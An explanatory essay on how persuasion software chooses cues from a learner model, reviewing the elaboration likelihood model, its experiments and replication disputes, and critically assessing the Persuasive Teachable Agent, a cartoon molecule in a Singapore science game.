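# How software agents choose persuasion cues to change a learner's motivation and ability, and when this becomes manipulation

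## Motivation, ability and persuasion cues: the psychological theory and its tests

A persuasion agent is software that chooses and delivers messages or signals in order to change what a person thinks or does. A cartoon character that coaxes a pupil through a science lesson is one. So is a chat program that helps a smoker quit, or a phone app that times its reminders to bring people back. These programs may have no code in common, but they all have four parts:

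- a learner model, which is the agent's running estimate of the person's state, such as how motivated they are today and how much they already know (a "learner" in this sense is anyone the agent tries to change, adults included);
- a stock of persuasion cues, meaning the messages and signals it can send: an expert's hint, a sad face, a reason, a reminder;
- a selection rule, the procedure that picks one cue from the stock, given the learner model;
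- a goal, which a school, a health service or a company usually sets, and which the learner may or may not share.

The learner model in a coaching app for walking might describe a man who could easily walk more but doesn't much care to. The app's selection rule picks a photograph of a cardiologist with one line of encouragement for him, but would pick two paragraphs on blood pressure for a keener user. This rule is based on the assumption that people will follow an expert if they can't be bothered to weigh reasons, while more motivated people want the reasons.

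The idea of using persuasion cues to change motivation and ability comes from the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a theory of attitude change by the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes the ELM and a close rival, the heuristic-systematic model, as the most popular psychological accounts of how people process persuasion by conversational agents. The designers of the Persuasive Teachable Agent, a character in a school science game, also drew on the ELM.

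### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, psychologists had run decades of experiments on persuasion but agreed on very little. Attributing a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some studies, made no difference in others and made it less persuasive in a few. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed seven postulates to make sense of these results. Their main idea is that the effect of an expert source, or of almost anything else in a message, depends on how much the audience thinks about the message.

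Elaboration is their word for careful thinking about the arguments in a message. It runs along a continuum from no thought at all to examining every argument and integrating it into what the person already believes. Their example is a Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks their own taxes under the new rules. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or rejects it because it raises taxes. Nobody has time to study every message as closely as the first citizen does, so people ration their effort.

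People are likely to elaborate on a message, or think about it carefully, only when they have both motivation and ability. Motivation is willingness to think about the message, which Petty and Cacioppo tie to a person's fairly conscious intentions and goals. It increases with personal relevance and with personal responsibility, since someone who must judge a proposal alone has more reason to think about it than one member of a large panel. People also differ in need for cognition, a stable tendency to enjoy effortful thought.

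Ability is a person's capacity to think about the message, and it can change without the person intending it. Prior knowledge raises it and distraction lowers it. Repetition can also raise it by giving the listener a second chance at an argument they missed.

When motivation and ability are both high, attitudes change by what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, in which the person weighs the arguments and is more or less convinced by them. When either is low, any change comes by the peripheral route, from a simple cue such as an attractive speaker or a pleasant feeling. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which a student who has studied tests each option against what they know about the subject, while one who has not studied, or does not care, reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer. The second student may be thinking hard, but not about the question itself.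 Peripheral persuasion can likewise involve real reasoning, as when a listener decides to trust a speaker because the speaker is arguing against their own interests.

The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most persuasion happens somewhere between them. Petty and Cacioppo postulate that the less people scrutinize arguments, the more peripheral cues influence them.

People can think carefully and still be biased. A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it, so they will probably judge the offers impartially. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents may also think hard, but they prefer one answer, and their thinking is biased toward it.

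The last postulate matters most to anyone who wants lasting change. It holds that attitudes formed centrally should persist longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed from cues. The proposed mechanism is rehearsal. To weigh arguments, a person must repeatedly recall what they already believe about the subject, which ties the new attitude to existing knowledge and makes it easier to retrieve. Absorbing a cue may take a single retrieval. Petty and Cacioppo allow that enough repetition can make a cue-based attitude durable too, which is how they explain the constant reminders of advertisers and political campaigns. They also describe how persuasion by the peripheral route can lead to later persuasion by the central route. If a slogan nudges someone into buying a product, owning it makes the product relevant to them and teaches them more about it,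 so they may well think carefully about the next message.

They also suggest that children rely on cues more than adults do, because children have less knowledge to test an argument against. They cite a 1975 experiment in which appeals to children's own behaviour and self-image worked better than arguments. Many persuasion agents are built for classrooms, so their typical users are children.

### One feature, several roles

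It would be convenient for a programmer if every item in the stock of cues came with a fixed label, "argument" or "peripheral cue". The ELM rules this out. Under what later writers call the multiple-roles principle, the same feature can work in different ways depending on the person and on how much they are thinking. Suppose a message comes from an expert:

- A distracted pupil hears that an engineer recommends an answer and accepts it. The expertise is a peripheral cue.
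- A patient choosing a surgeon studies the surgeon's training. Expertise is now an argument, because it bears directly on the merits of the choice.
- A pupil who is already thinking hard reads an ambiguous result charitably because the engineer favours it. The expertise has biased the thinking.
- A pupil who was about to skip the message decides that an engineer is worth five minutes. The expertise has changed how much thinking takes place.

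Petty and Cacioppo give a less clear-cut example, a cigarette advertisement that shows two riders in the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For smokers over fifty who worry about tar, the list may supply arguments. For teenage smokers, who smoke partly for a tough image, the mountains serve as an argument. For an older non-smoker who likes the view, the mountains could work as a mere cue. A teenage non-smoker may be impressed by the number of reasons without reading any of them.

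Some tactics can have opposite effects depending on the audience or the message. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes an earlier study in which rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when the topic mattered little to them, but interfered with their thinking when it mattered a lot and they would have been thinking anyway. Simply Psychology's reference article *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that distraction usually weakens a strong message by blocking the favourable thoughts the listener would have had, but can help a weak message because the listener is too busy to object.

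A selection rule such as "if motivation is low, show the expert" therefore relies on the unstated assumption that the expert will work as a cue on this learner at this moment.

### Two meanings of ability, and the usual stock of cues

Designers of persuasive software often work from a second theory that also uses the terms "motivation" and "ability". B. J. Fogg, a behaviour scientist at Stanford University, proposed in 2009 that a behaviour occurs when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. In Fogg's behaviour model, motivation is the wish to perform an action, and ability is having the time, money, physical strength and mental energy to do it right now. A prompt is anything that cues the person to act immediately, such as a phone notification. If the action is hard, a prompt will succeed only when the person is highly motivated, and Fogg usually advises making the action easier.

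In the ELM, motivation and ability refer to thinking about a message. A smoker who is desperate to quit but has no patience for a leaflet on nicotine has high motivation in Fogg's sense and low motivation in Petty and Cacioppo's. Someone who understands the leaflet but cannot get to the clinic has the ability to think about the message but lacks ability in Fogg's sense.

A learner model that stores "ability" as one number does not separate the ability to act from the ability to think. Low ability to act is always an obstacle, whatever the agent does. Low ability to think is an obstacle only for an agent that relies on arguments. It helps an agent that relies on peripheral cues, because such cues should work best on a tired or distracted learner. The remedies also differ, since a learner who has trouble thinking needs a shorter text and a quiet room, while a learner who has trouble acting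 needs somebody to book the appointment.

As for the cues themselves, the usual stock comes from Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist whose principles of influence Vonschallen and colleagues count among the most influential accounts of persuasive strategy. There are seven:

- reciprocity: people return favours;
- commitment and consistency: they stick to what they have already said or done;
- social proof: they do what others do;
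- authority: they defer to experts;
- liking: they agree with people they like;
- scarcity: they want what is running out;
- unity: they side with members of their own group.

Fogg's earlier work on persuasive technology adds that a computer can use such tactics itself, because people respond socially to a machine that displays emotion, offers praise or plays a social role. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that both lists catalogue what a persuader can do but don't explain how persuasion happens in the person being persuaded. The ELM is supposed to explain this, so it matters a good deal whether the ELM is right.

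### The exam experiment

In the classic test, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened to a taped proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. As a cover story, Petty and colleagues told them that the university was reviewing its policies and wanted the tapes rated for broadcast quality. The researchers varied three things.

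The researchers first varied relevance. Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, in time to affect them, and half that they would come in ten years. The researchers also varied the source, attributing the proposal either to a national commission on higher education led by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The same man read every tape. Finally, they varied the strength of the arguments. The strong version relied on statistics and data, for instance that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, for instance that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long.

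The study measured attitudes toward the exam on a standardised scale, where zero is the average and one unit is roughly one standard deviation. Eighteen other students, who heard no message, averaged −0.18.

| Message | High relevance (next year) | Low relevance (in ten years) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
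| Weak arguments, expert commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who expected to sit the exam, strong arguments scored on average 1.1 units higher than weak ones, while the expert source scored only 0.1 higher than the high-school class. Among students who would have left long before the exam, the difference between arguments was only 0.3, and the difference between sources was 0.7. The ELM predicts both shifts, and both were statistically significant. Relevance interacted with argument strength (F(1, 137) = 6.05) and with source expertise (F(1, 137) = 3.92).

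The second of those figures is only 0.01 above the cut-off for significance at the 5 percent level, which is about 3.91 for this sample. Every "show them an expert" rule relies on this finding.

There are more reasons for care in the details. Only two of the eight groups ended up significantly more favourable than the students who had heard nothing, and both were groups with high relevance and strong arguments. Under low relevance the expert did better than the high-school class, but neither source moved students reliably away from where they would have been anyway. Part of the apparent power of the expert may really be the weakness of the high-school class. (The comparison group was small, and the researchers recruited it about two years later, so a modest real effect could have escaped them.)

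The arguments also affected how the students judged the source. The commission's name raised their rating of how qualified the author was from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, but strong arguments raised it more, from 4.9 to 7.6.

The number of arguments a student remembered had almost no relation to how much the student agreed. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones, but the relevance of the topic made no difference to recall. Quizzing a pupil on the reasons an educational agent has given would therefore reveal little about whether those reasons had convinced the pupil.

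Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) found the same pattern again in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The arguments had more influence when the product mattered to the reader, and the endorsers had more influence when it did not.

### The replication dispute

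An agent cannot easily change when an exam takes effect, but it can try to find out how much a learner enjoys thinking. This trait, called need for cognition, is therefore an attractive one to include in a learner model. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris recruited students from the top and bottom thirds of a need-for-cognition questionnaire, gave them strong or weak arguments for the same kind of exam, and asked how good the arguments were. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher, but the difference was larger among students who enjoyed thinking, which is the interaction the ELM predicts. The interaction was large, accounting for about 17 percent of the variation left after removing the other effects (partial eta squared 0.17, 95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.29), in a sample of a little over a hundred.

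More than thirty years later, Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychological findings at some twenty sites, ran the study again with 2,365 people. Strong arguments were still more persuasive than weak ones, but there was no significant interaction between argument strength and need for cognition (F(1, 2361) = 0.13, p = 0.72). FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". That label is fair for the study as a whole but too favorable for the interaction, which is the part that tests the ELM.

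The replication measured need for cognition less reliably than the original study (0.67 against 0.87) because, to save time, it used six questionnaire items instead of 34. A larger concern was that the overall difference between strong and weak arguments explained only about 3 percent of the remaining variation, compared with 59 percent in 1983. If people barely notice that one set of arguments is better, their preference for it is unlikely to vary much with need for cognition. The Many Labs team considered this explanation, but found that sites with a clearer gap between strong and weak arguments did not show a larger interaction and, if anything, showed a smaller one.

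Petty and Cacioppo published a list of possible limitations of the Many Labs replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. Their revised procedure produced the interaction and the Many Labs procedure did not, which seemed to support the criticism. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then repeated that study at nine sites with 1,219 people.

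The result gave both camps some support. The revised procedure produced a statistically significant interaction (p < 0.001), but the effect was small (f² = 0.025), accounting for about 2.4 percent of the remaining variation. The 1983 effect would be about 0.2 on the same measure, eight times as large. Ebersole and colleagues could not show that the revised procedure did better than the Many Labs one (p = 0.135), but they still recommend using it with large samples in future work.

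Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, cite this exchange as part of a broader criticism of replication studies. They argue that a replication with a different result reveals little about a theory unless the researchers also rule out competing explanations, such as a questionnaire that no longer measures the same thing in the new sample. This criticism is somewhat convincing against the first replication but less so against the second, which used the procedure that one of the theory's founders had helped design and still found a much smaller effect.

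According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed the central prediction of the ELM. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size, because small studies that get published tend to be the ones with large effects, and pooling them does not remove that bias. Overall, the evidence suggests that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments, by a modest amount that a small study can easily miss or exaggerate. The two replication projects concerned need for cognition, so it remains unclear how large the effect of personal relevance would be in a test of the same scale.

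### Rival theories

Some psychologists accept the data but dispute the theory. Chaiken (1980) proposed the heuristic-systematic model at about the same time as the ELM. Its systematic processing is much like the ELM's central route, while heuristic processing means applying a rule of thumb, such as "experts can be trusted" or "a long message is a strong one". In the ELM, cues have less influence as people scrutinize the arguments more closely, but in Chaiken's model people can apply a rule of thumb and study the arguments at the same time, and they keep thinking until they feel confident enough.

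In Chaiken's first experiment, people who were highly involved in an issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability did not affect them. People with low involvement were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments is itself a cue, since anybody can notice that a list is long without reading it, so they held the number at eight and varied the quality. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) presents evidence that adding arguments makes a source seem more expert but also more obviously out to persuade, so the cue may not be a simple one.

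The difference between the models matters when a persuasion agent must decide whether to add an expert's badge to a message that already has good arguments and the learner is paying attention. If the two kinds of thinking can run together, the badge is perhaps worth adding. The exam experiment favours the ELM on this point, since with high relevance and strong arguments the message scored 0.64 when attributed to the commission and 0.61 when attributed to the high-school class. But each of those groups had only about 18 students.

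Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further and denied that there are two routes, though they thought the contribution of the dual-process theories was hard to overstate. In their own account, the unimodel, people always reason from evidence to conclusion by the same process, using if-then steps. "If an expert says so, it is true" is one such step, and "if exams raised scores elsewhere, they will raise them here" is another. Evidence differs in how hard it is to process. They argued that only motivated people used the arguments in the classic experiments because the arguments were long and complicated, while the cues were short and simple.

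The criticism fits the Missouri study fairly well, because students read the source's credentials in a line or two of background material but heard the arguments in an entire taped talk. According to Simply Psychology, Kruglanski and Thompson also maintain that the pattern reverses when the cue is harder to process than the arguments, so that a résumé of several pages sways mainly the people who are thinking hard.

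A defender of the ELM can answer with the multiple-roles principle, under which a résumé that someone studies carefully serves as an argument. This answer is consistent with what Petty and Cacioppo wrote in 1986, but it is also why critics call the theory hard to refute. If an expert can be a cue, an argument, a source of bias or a prompt to think more, then almost any result fits one of these roles, and the theorist can choose the role after seeing the data. Researchers make this worse when they infer how much people were thinking from the effect of argument quality, because the theory uses the amount of thinking to explain that effect.

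"Argument quality" has a similar problem. The Missouri team pretested arguments on students, then used those that drew mostly favourable thoughts as strong and those that drew objections as weak. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, concluded from their own experiment that this procedure mixes up an argument's strength (roughly, how convincingly it links the proposal to an outcome) with its valence (roughly, how much people want that outcome). A "strong" message in these studies may have succeeded partly because it promised a more desirable outcome.

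### What an engineer can use

The ELM is still a sensible source of questions for a learner model, such as whether the person has a reason to care about the message and whether they can follow it. If both are true, effort is better spent on good arguments than on a more impressive messenger. The ELM, the heuristic-systematic model and the unimodel all imply this, and the experiments mostly support it.

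The theory has no equation that turns a motivation of 0.4 and an ability of 0.7 into a probability of elaboration, and no threshold at which an expert source starts to persuade people more than an argument does. An agent that contains such figures got them from its programmers or from its own data. The effects are also averages over groups. The interaction Ebersole and colleagues found is so small that a study needs a little over 300 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so a need-for-cognition score is a weak basis for deciding what to show one pupil. A designer who wants to know whether a sad face or a hint works better in their own game should compare the two there.

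Elaboration is hard to measure. Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, separates objective elaboration, the thinking a person actually does, from subjective elaboration, the sense of having thought hard. The two can differ, and Petty and Cacioppo suggested that the sense of having thought hard may make people more confident in an attitude. An agent that asks a learner "did you think about this?" measures subjective elaboration, while time on the page measures neither kind very well.

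Most of these experiments also ended within the hour. They measured students' opinions of an exam or a product immediately after a message, but a tutor or a quit-smoking coach needs an effect that still holds a month later. In theory, the postulate about lasting attitudes addresses this gap, but it predicts that attitudes based on arguments last longer than those based on the simple signals that make up most agents' stock of cues.

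The biggest leap in applying the theory is from predicting what persuades people at a given level of motivation to raising that level. In the Missouri experiment, the researchers raised motivation by falsely telling students that the exam would affect them personally, and explained the deception afterwards. No peripheral cue made the students more willing to think. A designer who expects a sad face to make a pupil care about photosynthesis is relying on the multiple-roles principle's claim that a cue can change how much a person thinks, which the experiment did not test.

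## The Persuasive Teachable Agent: a game character that asks to be taught

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built a character whose design depends on that claim. The Persuasive Teachable Agent (PTA) is a cartoon water molecule in Virtual Singapura, a science game for lower secondary pupils. It asks pupils to teach it about diffusion (particles spreading from crowded areas to sparse ones) and osmosis (water moving through a membrane, as it does when entering a root). When the software scores a pupil as unmotivated or unable, the molecule offers a hint, looks sad or cries.

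The project was small, and its designers wrote all of the molecule's lines in advance. But they published nearly every step between a pupil's click and the molecule's tears, so readers can check those steps against the theory the designers cite. Lim's draft doctoral thesis, *Persuasive Teachable Agent for Intergenerational Learning* (2016), sets out the original design. Zeng's *Artificial Persuasion in Pedagogical Games* (2016) describes the rebuilt version that runs in the game. Zeng had already submitted the work as a final-year student project, *Persuasive teachable agent in pedagogical game* (2015).

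### Learning by teaching

A teachable agent is a program that plays the pupil while a child teaches it. Explaining a topic forces the child to organize what they know, and a wrong answer from the agent shows them where the explanation failed. Children can also tutor each other, but Lim notes that taking turns uses a lot of class time and that the child being tutored may gain less than the tutor.

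Researchers at Vanderbilt and Stanford developed the best-known teachable agent, Betty, for a program called Betty's Brain. Pupils teach Betty by drawing a concept map, a diagram in which labelled arrows join ideas such as "algae" and "oxygen". *Preparing Students for Future Learning with Teachable Agents* (Chin, Dohmen and colleagues, 2010) reports two classroom studies of agents of this kind and explains that the software uses the finished map to answer questions. A child who draws an arrow the wrong way round will therefore get a wrong answer.

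Lim also cites a 2009 study by Chase and colleagues, who found that pupils put more effort into learning on behalf of an agent than for themselves, and named this the protégé effect. This effect is the main reason to think a game character that asks to be taught could help pupils learn science.

The effect can't help a pupil who never teaches the agent. When the Nanyang group took an earlier version of Virtual Singapura into several schools, pupils enjoyed flying, walking on water and a shooting game in which teams combined carbon dioxide and water into food. Most of what they enjoyed was unrelated to the teachable agent. Lim concluded that the agent should do more to win pupils over, and proposed building persuasion theory into it.

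Yu, Miao and colleagues had remarked in *Teachable Agents in Virtual Learning Environments* that most work on educational agents pursued traditional goals and heavily emphasized learning outcomes. The group's interest in more than test results may help explain why the later tests of the PTA asked people whether they wanted to teach the molecule and seldom measured what they had learned from teaching it.

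### The game

The rebuilt game, VS Saga, has three scenes. In Knowledge Town the pupil meets the water molecule, which needs to get into the roots of a dying banana plant. A villager called Sharman explains diffusion, and the Mayor explains osmosis. In the Science Laboratory the pupil can watch both processes in a big tank. At the plant, the molecule asks for a lesson, and the pupil gives one by dragging terms into the blanks of a concept map and pressing "Teach!". If the map is correct, the molecule enters the root and the leaves recover. Otherwise the molecule asks for another lesson, and the game highlights the errors in red.

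Pupils can refuse almost all of this. They can decline the lesson on diffusion, put off the experiments, tell the molecule they cannot teach it, or chat with the animals, which Lim says the designers added as distractions. If a pupil accepts the game's invitation to talk to a rabbit, the molecule then sends a message about concentrating on the mission.

The persuasion is meant to keep pupils on the task the designers have set. This may well be good for the pupils, but the software does not ask what they want and treats any interest in the rabbit as a fault to correct.

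### From a click to a message

The program goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. Every five seconds it checks for new events. It can log fourteen kinds of dialogue event, such as "learn osmosis" or "chat with animal", as well as a time-out for inactive pupils and the success or failure of a lesson.
2. Each event raises or lowers one or more of six factors taken from the ELM.
3. Three of the factors feed a motivation score, and the other three feed an ability score.
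4. The program compares both scores with baselines that the designers fixed beforehand. If both are high, it does nothing.
5. If either score is low, it selects a persuasion cue, fetches the text and the matching facial expression from a database, and displays them in the molecule's panel.

The names of the six factors are the ones Petty and Cacioppo used, but their meanings have changed, in some cases by a lot.

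| Factor | In the ELM | In the PTA |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance | The issue matters to the person's own life | The event relates to the lesson topic |
| Personal responsibility | The person has to judge the message alone | The event shows that the pupil takes responsibility for learning |
| Need for cognition | The person generally enjoys effortful thought | The pupil is enjoying the learning process |
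| Prior knowledge | The person knows enough to weigh the arguments | The pupil has learned what is needed to teach the molecule |
| Distraction | Something interferes with thinking | The event is a distractor, such as a chat with a rabbit |
| Repetition | The person hears the message again | The pupil goes over the material again by teaching it |

The most serious change is to the meaning of personal relevance. In the exam experiment, relevance meant that students expected to sit the exam themselves, but in the PTA it means that the event relates to the syllabus. A bored pupil who clicks through the osmosis lesson therefore scores well on relevance, even if osmosis matters no more to that pupil than before.

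The agent has three sets of cues: hints from an expert source, support from an "attractive source" (Lim means popular individuals), and the molecule's own displays of emotion. In Lim's illustration of the original design, the program calculates how much persuasion the pupil needs, and a high value activates the "sad" emotion, which plays a "cry" animation.

It is less clear how the program chooses between cues such as a hint and a tear. In Lim's design, it first decides whether to work on motivation or ability, then picks a "suitable" cue. In Zeng's version, it picks the cue according to the attributes of the event, so a pupil who puts off the experiments gets a message about them. This is close to a lookup table. Neither design has the program record whether a cue worked on a pupil and use that to choose the next one. Lim lists modelling how users respond as future work.

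A planner called Goal Net keeps the steps in order. Zhiqi Shen, a member of the Nanyang group, proposed it in 2005 as a way to program agents around goals. A Goal Net is a diagram of states that the agent should reach, joined by transitions. Each transition can list tasks that the agent must finish before it moves on, and a state can contain a smaller net. The PTA's main net loops while the game runs. On each pass, the program detects an event and then enters one of three smaller nets, which are for learning from the pupil, practising what the pupil taught, and persuading.

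These nets are linked through events. If a pupil refuses to teach, the learning net records a rejection, and a later pass of the loop sends it to the persuasion net. A faulty concept map has the same effect, because Zeng reasons that failure may have discouraged the pupil. The persuasion net therefore handles both a pupil who tried hard but got osmosis wrong and one who refused to try, although it can show them different messages.

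### The fuzzy cognitive map

The motivation and ability scores come from a fuzzy cognitive map, a technique for modelling causes and effects that Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. The map is a network of nodes connected by arrows. Each node stands for something that can go up or down, such as an event, a factor or motivation itself, and has a value between −1 and 1. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1, which is positive if the first node raises the second and negative if it lowers it. In the PTA, arrows run from the events to the six factors, and from the factors to motivation or ability.

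To update the map, the program lists the current values of all the nodes in a row, A(t), and keeps the weights in a table, W, where the entry in row i and column j is the weight of the arrow from node i to node j. The new values are:

A(t+1) = f(A(t)W + A(t))

To update each node, the program multiplies the value of every other node that points to it by the weight of the connecting arrow, then adds the products to the node's existing value. The function f then brings the result back into the permitted range. The program may have to repeat this several times before the values settle.

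Zeng gives a three-valued threshold as an example of f. It turns any result of −0.5 or less into −1, any result of 0.5 or more into 1, and everything in between into 0.

An example with invented weights shows how much depends on them. Suppose that all the values start at 0 and the program counts −1 as low. The teacher in the laboratory mentions the diffusion tank, and a pupil picks the reply "Ok. Probably later." The node for this event goes from 0 to 1. The arrow from the event to personal responsibility has a weight of −1, so responsibility becomes −1.

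If the arrow from responsibility to motivation has a weight of 0.5, the sum for motivation is −1 × 0.5 + 0 = −0.5. The threshold turns this into −1, which is low, and the molecule starts persuading. If the weight is 0.4, the sum is −0.4, the threshold turns it into 0, and the molecule stays silent, even though the pupil did the same thing.

Because of the rounding, a pupil could also put off the experiments ten times with a weight of 0.4, and the motivation score would return to 0 every time, as long as the refusals affected only responsibility. With a weight of 0.5, the rounding can instead keep the score low if the program carries the old score forward, as the formula implies. If the score is −1 and responsibility then rises to 1, the sum for motivation is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the threshold turns back into −1. The score stays there until some other factor improves. A weight of 0.6 would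 fix this, since −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, which becomes 0, and the next round would raise the score to 1.

So three similar-looking weights produce three different agents: one that never reacts to this kind of refusal, one that never stops reacting to it, and one that behaves sensibly. A finer-grained f would make these jumps smaller, but the weights would still determine which learners count as unmotivated.

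Lim based the original map on what the group saw during its school visits, and recommends the technique partly because experts can draw such a map quickly, even when data are limited or missing. That is a fair reason to start with one, but it means the "motivation" score is the designers' opinion of what a click shows, expressed as a number. Testing that opinion would require comparing the scores with an independent measure of the pupils' motivation.

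Zeng suggests a way to improve the learner model. The report lists seven types of event that such a game could track. VS Saga tracks three of them, but not the pupil's location. Zeng reasons that a pupil whose recorded positions cluster around the main characters and the banana tree has probably been concentrating on the mission. Data mining could then help find links between such patterns and motivation, but it would still require a reliable measure of motivation.

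### How well the design fits the theory

The PTA is supposed to keep pupils on the central route, yet Lim classes all of its tools as peripheral cues. The multiple-roles principle could reconcile these claims if the molecule's tears made a pupil willing to think about osmosis. Lim and Zeng assume this happens but do not argue for it.

A defence is possible. Personal responsibility is one of the things that increase motivation in the ELM, and a molecule in distress may well make a pupil feel that somebody is depending on them. The protégé effect points the same way. As for the expert hints, a hint that explains osmosis is hardly a peripheral cue at all. It gives the pupil knowledge, which raises ability in the most ordinary way. On this reading the PTA could work, but the credit would belong mainly to the research on learning by teaching, and the ELM would add little beyond the labels on the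 nodes. (Whether it is acceptable to make a child feel responsible for a cartoon's tears depends on what counts as manipulation.)

Lim's draft also describes the ELM imprecisely in places. It describes people on the central route as having the ability "to perform a behaviour", which is Fogg's sense of "ability", not the ELM's. It also lists strong arguments among the influences on people on the peripheral route, which is roughly the reverse of what Petty and Cacioppo proposed.

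The confusion over ability also affects the game's scores. In Zeng's example scenes, a pupil who replies "Ok. Probably later" is scored as low in both motivation and ability, and so is a pupil who chats with the rabbit. But the reply doesn't show whether the pupil understands diffusion, since a pupil may understand it perfectly and still postpone an experiment.

The scoring is even odder in the scene with Sharman. When Sharman mentions diffusion, the game places a pupil who asks what the word means in the high-ability state and one who answers "Ok.... I see...." in the low-ability state. But the pupil who asks has just admitted to not knowing what diffusion is, while the other may be bored or may have already covered the topic. If prior knowledge is part of ability, as it is in both the ELM and the PTA's own list of factors, the scores could easily be the wrong way round. The game is probably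 detecting curiosity here, which belongs under motivation.

Lim's planner is supposed to treat low motivation and low ability differently when choosing a cue, and it should, since a lost pupil needs an explanation and a bored pupil needs a reason to care. If one click lowers both scores, the scores cannot show whether a pupil is lost or bored. Zeng has the same problem with pupils who refuse to teach the molecule, and writes that the refusal indicates either low motivation or low ability. The pupil's line in the game is "I'm afraid I cannot teach you", which might be a polite excuse or the truth.

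### What the tests found

Lim's first test was a spreadsheet simulation with no pupils. An imaginary learner applies diffusion, then adds osmosis, then adds evaporation, and the map produces three values at each stage. The "cue" value is the amount of persuasion the learner supposedly needs.

| Value | Steady state | Diffusion | + osmosis | + evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.8715 | 0.8626 | 0.8635 | 0.8641 |
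| Motivation | 0.9693 | 0.9231 | 0.9305 | 0.9359 |
| Ability | 0.9455 | 0.9139 | 0.9140 | 0.9141 |

Lim writes that the cue value gradually decreases as motivation and ability increase, which is how the agent ought to behave, but in the reported figures the cue value moves in the same direction as motivation at every step. Both fall between the steady state and the first event, then rise across the three events, with motivation going from 0.9231 to 0.9359. An agent that used these numbers would therefore persuade keen pupils slightly more than reluctant ones. One possible cause is a plus sign on an arrow that should have had a minus sign.

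Over the three events, the cue value changes by only about 0.0015 and ability by only about 0.0001, so it is hard to imagine a sensible baseline that would separate the values. The finished game may not have this problem, because Zeng's version decides whether to persuade by comparing motivation and ability directly with their baselines.

The tests with people were informal. In 2013 the group interviewed testers who had used either an ordinary teachable agent or a prototype of the PTA, and those with the PTA said they were more willing to teach it. *Persuasive Teachable Agent User Modeling* (Lim, Chan and colleagues, 2013) also mentions a small group study with "encouraging results" for interest in learning. *Persuasive Teachable Agent with Goal Net* (Lim, Ailiya and colleagues, 2014) presented a version with the planner. Its testers described the molecule as "a friend in need" and liked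 that it responded when they were idle, but they wanted a wider range of emotions and more persuasion during the teaching.

Lim's draft gives no statistical analysis of the interviews because the samples were too small. The interviews suggest that some people found the molecule likeable and well timed, which is useful to know while a game is still in development, but they don't show that anyone learned more science.

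Zeng's evaluation was a focus group of two secondary school teachers, two agent researchers and two game developers, with no pupils. They heard a fifteen-minute introduction to the model, saw a five-minute demonstration of the game, discussed it for forty-five minutes and then had short individual interviews. Some of the questions assumed that the PTA worked, such as how it was able to improve learning outcomes.

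One of the recorded comments is that the pupil is "unconsciously" supervised by the molecule and can be persuaded as soon as motivation drops. Zeng lists this as an advantage and adds that the agent can give more timely feedback than a human teacher because it monitors motivation and ability directly. An outsider might object to pupils being observed without realising it, particularly since the score being observed has the problems described above.

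In its other comment, the group pointed out that a slow learner with little prior knowledge should get more time to learn "instead of being persuaded immediately". This problem arises when the agent mistakes low ability for low motivation. Measured by a timer, a struggling pupil who pauses to think looks much like one who has given up. Zeng accepts the criticism and says a future version should take learning ability and prior knowledge into account.

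Zeng's conclusions are not entirely consistent. In the final chapter, Zeng writes that the focus group "demonstrated the effectiveness of the PTA", but a page later that no conclusions can be drawn about its effect on learning outcomes. The second statement is correct. The study lacked a test of the pupils' knowledge before and after they teach the molecule, which Zeng goes on to propose.

Lim planned a larger study in which pairs of people of different ages would teach the molecule together. Some pairs would use the PTA and others a teachable agent without persuasion. The game would record their mouse clicks, the time spent on each task and their attempts at teaching, and after twenty minutes of play they would fill in a questionnaire. The draft posted in January 2016 has question marks in place of the number of participants, their average age and the standard deviation. The tables of average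 ratings and the sections for the conclusion on each hypothesis are empty.

In the abstract of the same draft, Lim nevertheless states that the agent's persuasive feedback has "significant influence" on learners' decisions to take part. Lim makes the same claim in the abstract of the finished thesis, completed in 2016, again without a figure.

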